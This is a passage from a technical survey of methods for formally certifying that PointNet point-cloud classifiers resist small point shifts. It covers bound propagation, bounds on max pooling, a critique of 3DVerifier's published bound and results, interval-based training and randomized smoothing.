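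β-CROWN closes more of the gap by splitting the problem. It considers separately the clouds for which a particular ReLU's input is positive and those for which it is negative. Within each part that ReLU is linear, so its two lines coincide with it. If the verifier proves both parts safe, the whole ball is safe. If not, it splits again at another ReLU. The combined program, α,β-CROWN, is one of the strongest general verifiers and won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition in 2023 and 2024.

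Splitting can also tighten the bounds on products. Halving the range of one factor halves the largest error of the planes in each part. Shi, Jin and colleagues added this to α,β-CROWN as GenBaB, which can split the input of any nonlinear operation. Zero is the obvious place to split a ReLU, but a product has no obvious splitting point. GenBaB therefore computes good splitting points in advance for many possible ranges and stores them in a table. Building the table took about 12 minutes for each of the larger types of network. During verification, GenBaB estimates which split would improve the final bound most instead of trying them all.

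Shi, Jin and colleagues tested GenBaB on four vision transformers, which classify images and contain many products. They allowed each colour value to change by up to 1/255. They removed the images that plain CROWN could verify and those that an attack could get misclassified, then gave the verifier up to five minutes for each of the remaining 300. The earlier α,β-CROWN without splitting verified 22 of them, and GenBaB verified 242.

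Splitting at the products accounts for little of this improvement. When Shi, Jin and colleagues allowed splits only at ReLUs, the program still verified 235 of the 300 images. On two LSTMs, an older type of network whose products combine with other nonlinear functions, splitting raised the number of verified images from 25 to only 34 out of 200.

None of their networks was a PointNet, but the results suggest that splitting might help with a T-Net. It could be unusually efficient there because the same nine matrix entries multiply every point in the cloud. Halving the range of one entry tightens one of the nine products for every point. Halving all nine ranges would produce 512 smaller problems, a large number but possibly manageable for a program that solves many in parallel. Each split also has to tighten the bounds after the product enough to matter, however, and the results on vision transformers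 suggest that the ReLUs may be the bigger obstacle.

A verifier can also split the set of inputs directly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN divides a box of inputs into smaller boxes and processes tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor. This works well for control problems with few inputs, but a cloud of 64 points has 192 coordinates, and halving the range of each once would create 2¹⁹² boxes, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

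Support for the operations is no longer the main barrier. In 2021, Lorenz and colleagues noted that LiRPA, the software library underlying α,β-CROWN, could not handle max pooling. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* lists max pooling, convolutions and transformers among the supported operations. A program that accepts all of PointNet's operations may still produce bounds too loose to certify anything useful, especially when the maximum is taken over a thousand points.

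Research on bounding such products continues, mostly for transformers. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* focuses on the matrix products inside self-attention, the step in which words influence one another, and describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage. A tighter relaxation of those products could also help with the T-Net, which also multiplies two quantities that depend on the input.

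## Bounding the maximum over all points

Proofs about PointNet lose much of their precision at the maximum over the points. Image classifiers usually take a maximum over a small window, such as 2×2 pixels. PointNet takes each of its 1,024 maxima over the whole cloud, so for a cloud of 1,024 points, each maximum has 1,024 inputs. Lorenz and colleagues ran DeepPoly on a PointNet and measured the average gap between the lower and upper bounds after each layer. The gap began to widen sharply after the maximum.

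### Why the critical points are not enough

For a fixed cloud, only the critical points, which supply the largest value of each feature, affect the scores. Qi and colleagues also defined an "upper bound shape", which contains every point one could add without changing any feature. A cloud that includes all the critical points and stays within this shape gets the same scores as the original. As Lorenz and colleagues point out, this robustness doesn't cover an attacker who moves the critical points.

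When points move, a different point may supply the maximum. Suppose three points give a feature the values 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, and the permitted shifts can change each value by up to 0.04. The first value then lies between 0.86 and 0.94, the second between 0.81 and 0.89, and the third between 0.26 and 0.34. The second can exceed the first, so the verifier has to consider both. It can ignore the third, whose upper limit of 0.34 is below the first value's lower limit of 0.86.

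In larger clouds, more points probably remain candidates for the maximum, because the points lie closer together and neighbouring points tend to produce similar features. Loose bounds in the earlier layers can also keep a point as a candidate when no permitted shift would make its feature the largest.

### DeepPoly's constant upper bound

Let y be the maximum of the inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and let lᵢ and uᵢ be the lower and upper limits of xᵢ. Every input is a lower bound for y because y is at least as large as each of them. DeepPoly uses the input with the largest lower limit.

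An upper bound is harder, since no single input is guaranteed to be as large as y. As Lorenz and colleagues describe it, DeepPoly uses the largest of the upper limits, which is a constant:

y ≤ max(u₁, …, uₙ)

DeepPoly's constant upper bound on the maximum y is valid, but it discards the connection between y and the points. For example, let y = max(x₁, x₂), where x₁ lies between −1 and 0.25 and x₂ lies between 0 and 1. DeepPoly's upper bound on y is then 1. Suppose the margin is 0.5 + x₂ − y, where the separate x₂ term comes from another feature that depends on the same point in the same way. Since y can exceed x₂ by at most 0.25, the smallest possible margin is 0.25. Using only y ≤ 1, the verifier can only show that the margin is at least 0.5 + x₂ − 1, which can be as low as −0.5, so it cannot prove that the label stays the same.

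### 3DCertify's convex hull

3DCertify first checks whether one input is always the largest. If x₁ lay between −1 and −0.1 instead, x₂ would always be the largest, so y = x₂ would be exact.

Otherwise, it considers each possible winner separately. In the original example, either x₁ is the largest and y = x₁, or x₂ is the largest and y = x₂. Each case describes a flat piece of the graph of y. 3DCertify computes the convex hull of these pieces, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The top of this shape consists of two planes:

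y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75·x₂
y ≤ 0.2 + 0.2·x₁ + x₂

Checking the four corners of the rectangle is enough to show that these bounds are valid. The maximum is convex, so a plane that lies on or above it at every corner lies on or above it throughout the rectangle.

| x₁ | x₂ | y | DeepPoly's constant | 0.25 + 0.75·x₂ | 0.2 + 0.2·x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
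| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

3DCertify keeps only one plane, to save time in the later layers. It chooses the plane with the lower peak value over the rectangle. That value is 1 for the first plane and 1.25 for the second, so it keeps y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75·x₂. The margin in the example is then at least 0.25 + 0.25·x₂, which gives the exact minimum of 0.25.

Averaged over the rectangle, DeepPoly's constant is about 0.5 above the true maximum, while each of the two planes is about 0.12 above it. Even so, Lorenz and colleagues say they can't prove that their bound is always more precise, so they rely on experiments to show that it usually is.

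The time to compute the hull grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 3DCertify can't compute it for a whole cloud at once. It divides the inputs into groups of up to ten, bounds the maximum of each group, and then uses those maxima as inputs to another round. With groups of eight, 64 points need two rounds and 1,024 points need four. Each round can make the bound looser.

Lorenz and colleagues certified 93.5% of the correctly classified objects whether they used groups of 4, 8 or 12, although larger groups should in principle give tighter bounds. They tested clouds of 64 points with rotations of up to 3 degrees in either direction. The average time rose from 56 to 76 and then 119 seconds as the groups grew, and groups larger than 12 took more than three hours per cloud.

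### Building the maximum from ReLUs

A verifier that already handles ReLUs can avoid a special rule for the maximum. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) splits a large maximum into nested maxima of two inputs and rewrites each of these with ReLUs. In essence,

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

In the example, x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 0.25. The usual upper line for the ReLU then gives

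y ≤ 2/9 + x₁/9 + 8·x₂/9

This plane is a weighted average of 3DCertify's two planes and has the same average height over the rectangle as they do. Any weighted average of valid upper bounds is also a valid upper bound, so a verifier could tune the weights for each proof. *CAPM* (2024), a verifier for image classifiers, also splits the maximum into ReLUs and leaves the parameters of the resulting bounds adjustable. The drawback for PointNet is that a maximum over 1,024 points needs ten rounds of pairwise maxima.

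The maximum can also be encoded exactly by giving a solver a yes-or-no variable for each input that marks whether that input is the largest. With 64 points and 1,024 features, this takes 65,536 variables, minus those for inputs that can't be the largest.

### MaxLin's formula

A verifier can find some faces of the hull without computing the whole hull. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) derives several of them directly from the limits of the inputs. One of these bounds starts at the largest lower limit and adds a term for each input that could be the maximum. For two inputs, it gives 3DCertify's second plane. With many inputs, the terms can add up to a useless bound. For 64 inputs between 0 and 1, the bound is the sum of the inputs, which can reach 64 although the maximum never exceeds 1.

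Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by using only one input in their upper bound. Their verifier, MaxLin, finds the input xᵢ with the largest upper limit and the input xⱼ with the second largest. If lᵢ is at least uⱼ, then xᵢ always wins and y = xᵢ. Otherwise,

y ≤ uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) · (xᵢ − lᵢ)

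The right side rises linearly from uⱼ, when xᵢ is at its lowest, to uᵢ, when xᵢ is at its highest. If another input is the largest, y is at most uⱼ, so the bound holds. If xᵢ is the largest, the bound holds because the right side starts above lᵢ and stays above xᵢ until the two meet at uᵢ. In the example, the formula gives 0.25 + 0.75·x₂, the same plane that 3DCertify chose, but doesn't require computing a hull.

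To bound the maximum from below, MaxLin uses the input whose range has the highest midpoint, while DeepPoly uses the one with the largest lower limit. If x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0 and 2, DeepPoly uses x₁, which is at least 0.4, and MaxLin uses x₂, which has the higher midpoint but can be as low as 0. Both bounds are valid, and which gives the better margin depends on the rest of the network.

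Xiao and colleagues also prove that when the maximum follows a ReLU, as it does in PointNet, the upper bound is the best possible as measured by the volume between the bounds on the two steps combined. They consider the steps together because a bound that fits the maximum well on its own may fit badly once the verifier substitutes the ReLU's bounds into it.

They tested MaxLin on PointNets from the 3DCertify project, allowing every coordinate to change by up to 0.005. The baselines included Ti-Lin, an earlier verifier by some of the same researchers that minimises the volume for the maximum alone. Each test used 100 objects, but the reported percentages appear to be shares of only the correctly classified ones, since 72.73%, for instance, is 56 out of 77.

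| Points | DeepPoly | 3DCertify | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.73% | 74.03% | 74.03% | 74.03% |
| 32 | 54.88% | 58.54% | 58.54% | 64.63% |
| 64 | 32.56% | 40.70% | 36.05% | 47.67% |
| 128 | 4.55% | 11.36% | 2.27% | 14.77% |
| 256 | 1.12% | 4.49% | 1.12% | 4.49% |

MaxLin was also much faster than 3DCertify. With 64 points, it took 37 seconds per object on average, compared with 96 for 3DCertify, 43 for Ti-Lin and 36 for DeepPoly. With 256 points, MaxLin took 200 seconds, 3DCertify 495, Ti-Lin 248 and DeepPoly 178.

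Xiao and colleagues attribute the ties between MaxLin and 3DCertify at 16 and 256 points to a permitted shift that was too small to separate the methods. That is plausible at 16 points, where most objects were easy to certify. But at 256 points each method certified only about four of 89 objects, so the shift there seems to have been too large for either method.

The following argument suggests why better formulas help less as clouds grow. The average of a linear function over a box of inputs equals the average of its values at any two opposite corners. The maximum is uᵢ at the corner where xᵢ is at its highest and all other inputs are at their lowest. At the opposite corner it is uⱼ, unless xᵢ is always the largest input. So the average of any linear upper bound is at least (uᵢ + uⱼ)/2, and the average of MaxLin's bound equals this value.

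With many points, the two largest upper limits are likely to be close together. If they are 1 and 0.98 and xᵢ ranges from 0 to 1, MaxLin's bound is 0.98 + 0.02·xᵢ, only slightly lower than DeepPoly's constant of 1. No other linear upper bound can be much lower on average, though a different one might give a tighter bound on a particular margin. Splitting the problem into cases could avoid this limitation.

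Splitting doesn't always outperform a better formula. Xiao and colleagues report that, on an image classifier with max pooling, MaxLin certified more images than α,β-CROWN and ran up to 96.5 times as fast.

### The rule printed in the 3DVerifier paper

Mu and colleagues describe a different upper bound for 3DVerifier. If one input always wins, they use that input's limits. Otherwise, they bound the maximum from below by the input with the largest lower limit, as DeepPoly does, and from above by the input with the largest upper limit:

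y ≤ xₖ, where uₖ is the largest upper limit

This bound is not valid in general. When x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and x₂ lies between 0 and 1, the rule gives y ≤ x₁. But if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the maximum y is 1, which is greater than x₁.

The problem can arise whenever the verifier uses this rule. Since y is never smaller than xₖ, the rule is correct only if xₖ is always the largest input. But the verifier uses the rule only when the limits don't guarantee which input is largest. Some other input then has an upper limit above lₖ, so the limits allow it to exceed xₖ.

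Such a bound could certify a label that an attacker can change. Suppose the margin in this example is 0.5 + x₁ − y. The printed rule gives a smallest margin of 0.5, so the test passes. But at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the true margin is −0.5 and the label is wrong. MaxLin's formula gives y ≤ 1 + 0.5·x₁, which makes the smallest margin −0.5, the exact value. DeepPoly's constant gives −1.5. Both values are negative, so the test correctly fails with either bound.

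The formula may be a misprint. Mu and colleagues say they based their rule on DeepPoly, whose upper bound is the constant uₖ, and replacing xₖ with uₖ would make the rule valid. The misprint doesn't affect the certified radii if their program uses uₖ, but if it uses xₖ, the radii for networks with max pooling lack a valid proof, although they could still be correct. Their released code could show which one the program uses. The results for average pooling without T-Nets don't depend on this rule.

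### What happens as clouds grow

Lorenz and colleagues compared three rules for bounding the maximum on clouds of 16 to 1,024 points. They rotated each object by up to 3 degrees in either direction and treated the whole range of angles as one problem. The table gives the share of correctly classified objects that were certified with each rule.

| Points | CNN-Cert's rule | DeepPoly's rule | 3DCertify's rule |
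|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.7% | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| 32 | 3.6% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 64 | 3.3% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| 128 | 2.2% | 72.2% | 81.1% |
| 256 | 4.4% | 51.1% | 66.7% |
| 512 | 5.6% | 39.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,024 | 6.7% | 28.1% | 37.1% |

3DCertify's rule makes little difference for small clouds, where DeepPoly already certifies nearly all objects. Its advantage is largest for clouds of 256 points, where it certifies 15.6 percentage points more objects than DeepPoly. At 1,024 points, almost two thirds of the objects remain uncertified even with 3DCertify's rule.

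The differences within each row come from the rules alone, since the networks and objects are the same. The fall from top to bottom is harder to interpret, because Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate network for each cloud size, and some of the networks may be less robust.

Mu and colleagues report no such decline. In their tests on five-layer PointNets with max pooling, 3DCertify's average certified l∞ radius was 0.0079 with 64 points, 0.0070 with 512 and 0.0085 with 1,024. These networks have fewer layers than those of Lorenz and colleagues, and an average radius can stay steady while the share of radii above a fixed limit falls. Still, the results suggest that adding points doesn't always weaken the proof.

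### Why average pooling is exact

Average pooling replaces the maximum with the mean:

y = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n

This is a weighted sum, so the verifier can substitute backwards through it exactly, as with any linear layer. The substitution doesn't require bounds on the inputs or depend on which input is largest, whether the cloud has 16 points or 1,024.

Lorenz and colleagues found that when adversarially trained networks were given 256 points instead of 64, certification rates fell much less with average pooling than with max pooling. Average pooling reduced accuracy by roughly 5 percentage points.

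Changing the main pooling layer may not be enough for a PointNet with T-Nets. The T-Net in the 13-layer network of Mu and colleagues also takes a maximum over the points, and a loose bound on that maximum widens the bounds on the entries of the T-Net's output matrix.

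## What has been measured, and how far the numbers can be trusted

Much of what is known about certified robustness to point shifts comes from two experiments. Mu and colleagues searched for the largest radius that 3DVerifier could certify for each cloud. Lorenz and colleagues fixed ε at 0.01 and counted how many objects 3DCertify could certify after different kinds of training. 3DCertify dates from 2021, and the journal version of 3DVerifier came out in November 2022, in an issue dated 2024.

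### Radii without T-Nets

Mu and colleagues drew 100 objects at random from the ModelNet40 test set and used the same 100 throughout, representing them as clouds of 64, 512 or 1,024 points. They verified only the clouds that each network classified correctly, and the networks' accuracies range from 70% to 87%, so the averages for different networks probably cover slightly different objects.

Their networks are smaller and less accurate than the original PointNet. A seven-layer version without T-Nets, described in an appendix, has 443,656 learned weights, compared with about 0.8 million in the original, and its widest layer computes 512 features instead of 1,024. Their best network without T-Nets reaches 82.1% accuracy, while Qi and colleagues reported 87.1%.

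The next table gives the average l∞ radii for the networks without T-Nets. The attack column shows the smaller of the average PGD and CW attack distances, which is the PGD distance in every row except the one for the nine-layer max-pooling network with 64 points.

| Points | Pooling | Layers | 3DVerifier | 3DCertify | Attack | Attack ÷ 3DVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | average | 5 | 0.0122 | 0.0080 | 0.0222 | 1.8 |
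| 64 | average | 9 | 0.0044 | 0.0034 | 0.0166 | 3.8 |
| 64 | max | 5 | 0.0137 | 0.0079 | 0.0222 | 1.6 |
| 64 | max | 9 | 0.0051 | 0.0036 | 0.0201 | 3.9 |
| 512 | average | 5 | 0.0104 | 0.0063 | 0.0221 | 2.1 |
| 512 | max | 5 | 0.0108 | 0.0070 | 0.0243 | 2.3 |
| 512 | max | 9 | 0.0048 | – | 0.0153 | 3.2 |
| 1,024 | average | 5 | 0.0145 | – | 0.0356 | 2.5 |
| 1,024 | max | 5 | 0.0135 | 0.0085 | 0.0345 | 2.6 |

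In the seven rows with results for both verifiers, 3DVerifier's average radius is between 29% and 73% larger than 3DCertify's. Mu and colleagues also print each improvement as a percentage, which matches the radii in six of these rows. In the seventh, for 512 points and average pooling, they misprint the improvement as 15.5%. The radii are 0.0104 for 3DVerifier and 0.0063 for 3DCertify, an improvement of 65.1%.

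The two dashes mark networks on which 3DCertify stopped after a few clouds. Mu and colleagues repeated those comparisons with ten clouds each. 3DVerifier certified 0.0052 on average, compared with 0.0030 for 3DCertify, on the nine-layer network, and 0.0141 compared with 0.0107 on the network with 1,024 points. Ten clouds are too few to estimate the size of the advantage reliably.

### Run times

Mu and colleagues timed one step of the binary search on a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon processor with 512 GB of memory. The last two rows come from the runs with ten clouds.

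| Points | Pooling | Layers | 3DVerifier (seconds) | 3DCertify (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | average | 5 | 0.51 | 1.59 | 3.1 |
| 64 | average | 9 | 8.87 | 92.08 | 10.4 |
| 64 | max | 5 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 1.4 |
| 64 | max | 9 | 8.33 | 51.43 | 6.2 |
| 512 | average | 5 | 15.27 | 100.44 | 6.6 |
| 512 | max | 5 | 7.65 | 18.52 | 2.4 |
| 1,024 | max | 5 | 14.37 | 21.01 | 1.5 |
| 512 | max | 9 | 58.31 | 487.21 | 8.4 |
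| 1,024 | average | 5 | 50.05 | 472.15 | 9.4 |

The biggest ratio in the tables is 10.4, or one order of magnitude, which is less than the "orders-of-magnitude improvement" claimed in the abstract for large networks. On some of the shallow networks, the two programs take nearly the same time.

Average pooling takes longer to verify than max pooling in most of these rows, although it is easier to bound. A likely reason is that a linear bound on an average has coefficients for every point, whereas the usual bounds on a maximum involve only one or a few.

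### What the gap to the attacks can mean

For the five-layer network with 64 points and average pooling, the distance between proof and attack depends heavily on the norm:

| Norm | Certified radius | CW | PGD | CW ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 0.0122 | 0.0270 | 0.0222 | 2.2 |
| l₂ | 0.0433 | 0.4207 | 0.5278 | 9.7 |
| l₁ | 0.0553 | 2.5030 | 3.2103 | 45 |

In l∞ this leaves a fairly narrow range for the average ε_min, if the proofs are sound and the attacks succeeded on every cloud. In l₁ the range is so wide that the certified radius is almost useless for estimating how far the points must move.

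A wide range can come from loose proofs, weak attacks or both. For l₂, the table shows that weak attacks are partly responsible, at least if the l₂ figures measure the shift of the whole cloud. A cloud of 64 points has 192 coordinates, so if none of them changes by more than s, the l₂ norm of the whole shift is at most √192·s, or about 13.9·s. PGD's l∞ shifts averaged 0.0222, so their average l₂ size is at most 0.308. Both attacks designed for l₂ found larger shifts than that. Using the l∞ shifts instead reduces the ratio from 9.7 to at most 7.1, provided PGD succeeded on the same clouds. In the nine-layer version, the same substitution reduces it from 27 to 16.

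The choice of attack also matters a lot in l∞. For 512 points and average pooling, CW needed an average shift of 0.0705 to change the label, while PGD needed only 0.0221. The CW distance is 6.8 times the certified radius and the PGD distance is 2.1 times, so the smallest shift that changes the label is, on average, at most 2.1 times the certified radius.

Depth seems to reduce the certified radius more than the attack distance. With 64 points and average pooling, going from five layers to nine reduced the certified radius by 64% but the smaller attack distance by only 25%. With max pooling, the reductions were 63% and 9%. The deeper networks may be somewhat easier to attack, but most of the lost radius probably comes from bounds that get looser with every layer. The attacks may also work less well on deeper networks, in which case looser bounds would explain less of the loss.

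### The jump with T-Nets

The average radii for networks with T-Nets are far larger. Five configurations appear in both sets of results, with the same number of points, pooling and stated depth:

| Points | Pooling | Layers | Certified l∞, without → with T-Net | CW l∞ distance, without → with T-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | average | 5 | 0.0122 → 0.341 (28 times) | 0.0270 → 0.727 (27 times) |
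| 64 | average | 9 | 0.0044 → 0.316 (72 times) | 0.0231 → 0.832 (36 times) |
| 64 | max | 5 | 0.0137 → 0.554 (40 times) | 0.0342 → 0.791 (23 times) |
| 64 | max | 9 | 0.0051 → 0.541 (106 times) | 0.0201 → 0.846 (42 times) |
| 512 | max | 9 | 0.0048 → 0.109 (23 times) | 0.0296 → 0.693 (23 times) |

The size of this movement depends on the scale of the clouds, which Mu and colleagues do not state. If they scaled each object to a sphere of radius 1, as is usual, a limit of 0.341 allows every point of a one-metre chair to move 17 centimetres along each axis, or almost 30 centimetres diagonally, enough to make most chairs unrecognisable.

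There is a limit to how large such radii can be. Suppose a network labels one cloud a chair and another a lamp, with certified l∞ radii r₁ and r₂. Pair the points of the two clouds in any way, and let d be the largest coordinate difference within a pair. If r₁ + r₂ were greater than d, some cloud partway between the two would lie in both balls, and the network would have to label it both a chair and a lamp. Therefore

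r₁ + r₂ ≤ d

Two objects of different classes can both have a radius of 0.554 only if they are at least 1.108 apart. Even a thin upright pole and a flat horizontal plate, both centred in the unit sphere, are at most 1 apart, because the pole extends only in height and the plate only sideways. Real objects of different classes are often much more alike. An average of 0.554 over all the test objects is hard to believe if the clouds fit in the unit sphere and the radii rule out every wrong class. This argument doesn't apply to targeted radii, because a proof that a chair can't be labelled a table doesn't rule out its being labelled a lamp.

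The attack distances are just as strange on that scale, where a limit of 1 lets an attacker collapse any object into a single point. CW needed average shifts between 0.69 and 0.846 on the five networks in the table. By comparison, Sun and colleagues fooled a PointNet on most clouds with a limit of 0.01.

A different unit of length can't be the whole explanation, though it would be the simplest. It would enlarge the certified radii and the attack distances together, but by the same factor in every norm. For the five-layer network with average pooling, the CW distance with the T-Net is 27 times the distance without it in l∞, 4 times in l₂ and only 0.8 times in l₁.

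The networks may also differ in more than the T-Net. A T-Net adds layers and products, so verification should take longer if the rest of the network stays the same, but it takes less time in four of the five matched configurations. For the five-layer network with average pooling, a search step takes 0.12 seconds with the T-Net and 0.51 seconds without. Some of the networks with T-Nets may therefore have fewer or narrower layers elsewhere. The T-Net itself may also make a network more robust, but an improvement of 20 to 100 times without any special training would be remarkable and need independent confirmation.

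Mu and colleagues consider the gap between their proofs and the attacks reasonable because, by their account, attack distances were about ten times the certified radii in earlier work on images and in their own tests without T-Nets. The ratio of the averages is roughly ten in some of their l₂ results without T-Nets. With T-Nets, it is between 1.2 and 7.1, and for the five-layer network with average pooling it is 2.1 in l∞.

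Against CW, the three nine-layer networks without T-Nets have l∞ ratios between 3.9 and 6.2, while five of the six with T-Nets have ratios between 1.6 and 2.6. The smaller gap with T-Nets is puzzling, because the T-Net's products should make the proofs looser.

### A certified minimum above an attack minimum

In their T-Net results, Mu and colleagues report a smallest certified l∞ radius of 0.021 for the five-layer network with 64 points and average pooling, but a smallest CW attack distance of 0.011. These figures are inconsistent, because no attack should succeed within the certified radius.

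At least six things could have gone wrong:

- The two minima may cover different clouds. If the researchers left out clouds for which the verifier found no useful radius, for example, the cloud with the smallest attack distance might be missing from the certified results.
- The proofs may rule out one chosen class while the attack accepts any wrong label.
- The attack program may measure shifts differently, for instance before the clouds are rescaled or as an average over coordinates.
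- One number may be a typing error. An attack minimum of 0.11 would pass the check.
- The attack may have counted a success that wasn't one, such as a cloud whose label was already wrong before any point moved.
- The proofs may be unsound because of an error in the program or the method. The invalid rule printed for the maximum is one candidate, because the T-Net described in the paper takes a maximum over the points even when the main network averages them.

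The tables don't contain enough information to choose between these explanations. The T-Net results have 30 rows (ten networks in three norms), and the other 29 pass the check. This is only weak support for the proofs, because the check compares only the smallest certified radius with the smallest attack distance and can miss errors on all the other clouds. For example, if two clouds have certified radii of 0.01 and 0.30 and attack distances of 0.02 and 0.20, they pass the check, even though the second cloud's certificate is false because an attack succeeds within its certified radius.

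Listing the certified radius and attack distance for each cloud would allow a much better test. Other researchers could also run several attacks inside every certified ball. A single cloud that changed the label would disprove the certificate, provided the attack had the same goal and the same limit on shifts as the certificate. If the attacks repeatedly failed, a serious error in the verifier would at least be less likely.

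### Training networks that are easier to certify

The networks discussed so far were hard to certify partly because nobody had trained them for it. Lorenz and colleagues compared three kinds of training on PointNets without T-Nets, including ordinary training and adversarial training with an attack that takes a single gradient step. They say this adversarial training takes far less time than training with PGD and gives similar certified robustness.

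Their third method, interval-based training, comes from *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*. It builds interval bound propagation, the cruder alternative to linear bounds, into the training itself. For every training cloud, the program starts with an interval of width 2ε around each coordinate. If a layer computes W·z + b, and the intervals for z have midpoints m and half-widths h, then the new intervals have

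midpoints W·m + b
half-widths |W|·h

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU or a maximum over the points, the program applies the operation to the lower ends and the upper ends separately.

At the output, the method takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. Training then adjusts the weights to improve both these worst-case scores and the ordinary ones. Propagating the intervals takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as an ordinary pass through the network, which is much less than running a full verifier at every training step.

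In the toy classifier with ε = 0.1, the ordinary scores for A, B, C and D are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.2, and the pessimistic scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. A still comes first, but its lead over B shrinks from 0.25 to 0.1, and training would push that lead up. At ε = 0.2, B's pessimistic score of 0.85 exceeds A's 0.8. This would count as a mistake in training, although no permitted shift changes the label.

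Interval-based training penalises a network for loose bounds as well as for real weaknesses, so it favours weights for which even crude intervals give useful bounds. This makes the network easier to verify but limits what it can learn, which tends to reduce accuracy.

Lorenz and colleagues tested all three methods at ε = 0.01 in the l∞ norm. The certified columns give the share of correctly classified objects, from a random sample of 100 test objects.

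| Pooling | Training | Accuracy, 64 points | Certified, 64 points | Accuracy, 256 points | Certified, 256 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | ordinary | 85.7% | 0% | 86.1% | 0% |
| Max | adversarial | 84.4% | 22.2% | 85.6% | 3.2% |
| Max | interval-based | 77.6% | 91.4% | 79.1% | 84.7% |
| Average | ordinary | 81.9% | 0% | 84.0% | 0% |
| Average | adversarial | 80.1% | 47.7% | 80.7% | 43.7% |
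| Average | interval-based | 72.7% | 85.3% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

With max pooling and 64 points, interval-based training lowers accuracy on unaltered clouds by 8.1 percentage points compared with ordinary training, but raises the certified share from 0% to 91.4%. Multiplying accuracy by the certified share gives an approximate certified accuracy of 71% for interval-based training and 19% for adversarial training.

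The verifier may be too loose to certify some robust objects, so the 0% certified after ordinary training doesn't mean that an attacker can change every label. The same uncertainty applies after adversarial training. With max pooling and 64 points, 77.8% of the correctly classified objects have no certificate, and Lorenz and colleagues report no attack that would show how many of these are vulnerable. After interval-based training, only 8.6% have no certificate, so a tighter verifier could certify few more.

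When a classifier is trained adversarially, 3DCertify certifies more objects with average pooling, which DeepPoly can encode exactly. With interval-based training, it certifies more with max pooling, which Lorenz and colleagues attribute to the training intervals being less precise for average pooling. They recommend max pooling because it also gives higher accuracy.

A network given interval-based training with max pooling on clouds of 2,048 points reached 77.4% accuracy, and 3DCertify certified 94.9% of the objects it classified correctly. Taking the maximum over many points, which weakened the rotation proofs for ordinary networks, therefore did not prevent a high certified share here. The share was 91.4% for 64 points, 84.7% for 256 and 94.9% for 2,048, so it does not rise or fall steadily with the number of points. Each figure comes from a separately trained network and roughly 80 objects.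 With so few objects, chance alone can move a share near 90% by about 6 percentage points in either direction, so the differences between the networks may mean little.

Another test by Lorenz and colleagues helps to explain why independent shifts are so difficult to certify against. A shear slides each point sideways in proportion to its height. On clouds of 64 points, they certified 93.5% of correctly classified objects against shears that change coordinates by up to 0.02, apparently after ordinary training. In the table above, ordinary networks had no certificates against independent shifts of up to 0.01. An attacker who can only shear the object chooses two numbers that determine how every point moves, while one who can shift the points independently chooses 192, three for each point.

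## Guarantees from random noise and from voting

Randomized smoothing and voting give guarantees without analysing the network's layers. Both build a new classifier that runs the network on many altered copies or small parts of the cloud and returns the most common label. The guarantee covers this new classifier, not the network inside it.

Smoothing changes the meaning of "certified radius". A radius of 0.01 from 3DVerifier means that PointNet itself keeps its label for shifts up to that limit. The same radius from smoothing guarantees only the majority label. PointNet's own label may change after a much smaller shift, so an attack that fools PointNet alone inside the radius doesn't contradict the certificate. Users benefit from the guarantee only if they run the whole smoothing procedure on every cloud, which can take thousands of passes through the network. But smoothing works for any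 network, because it doesn't need bounds for the maximum or the T-Net.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of every point. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the network gives most often to these noisy copies. Let p_A be the probability of that label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Pérez S., Pérez and colleagues, in *3DeformRS*, give the radius within which the smoothed label can't change:

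R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. It is 0 for a probability of 50% and about 1 for 84%. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the network labels 80% of the noisy copies "chair" and 10% "stool". Then Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and the radius is σ/2 times the difference, or 0.05 × 2.12 ≈ 0.106.

The formula is for the worst-case network with these two probabilities. If an attacker shifts the cloud by a distance r, all the noisy copies shift with it. The probability of "chair" can then fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and that of "stool" can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). These two bounds are equal at r = R.

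The noise covers all 3n coordinates together, so r is the joint length of all the shifts and R is an l₂ radius for the whole cloud. If every point in a 1,024-point cloud moves the same distance, a radius of 0.106 allows each point to move 0.106/√1024 ≈ 0.0033.

We can check this on the toy classifier by keeping only classes A and C, so that the label is A whenever p₁ + p₂ is positive. With σ = 0.5, the noisy sum is positive 76% of the time, so p_A is 0.76, p_B is 0.24, and the formula gives 0.354. This equals the whole-cloud l₂ distance to the boundary found earlier. Any other σ gives the same radius, because the formula is derived for the worst case, which is a straight boundary.

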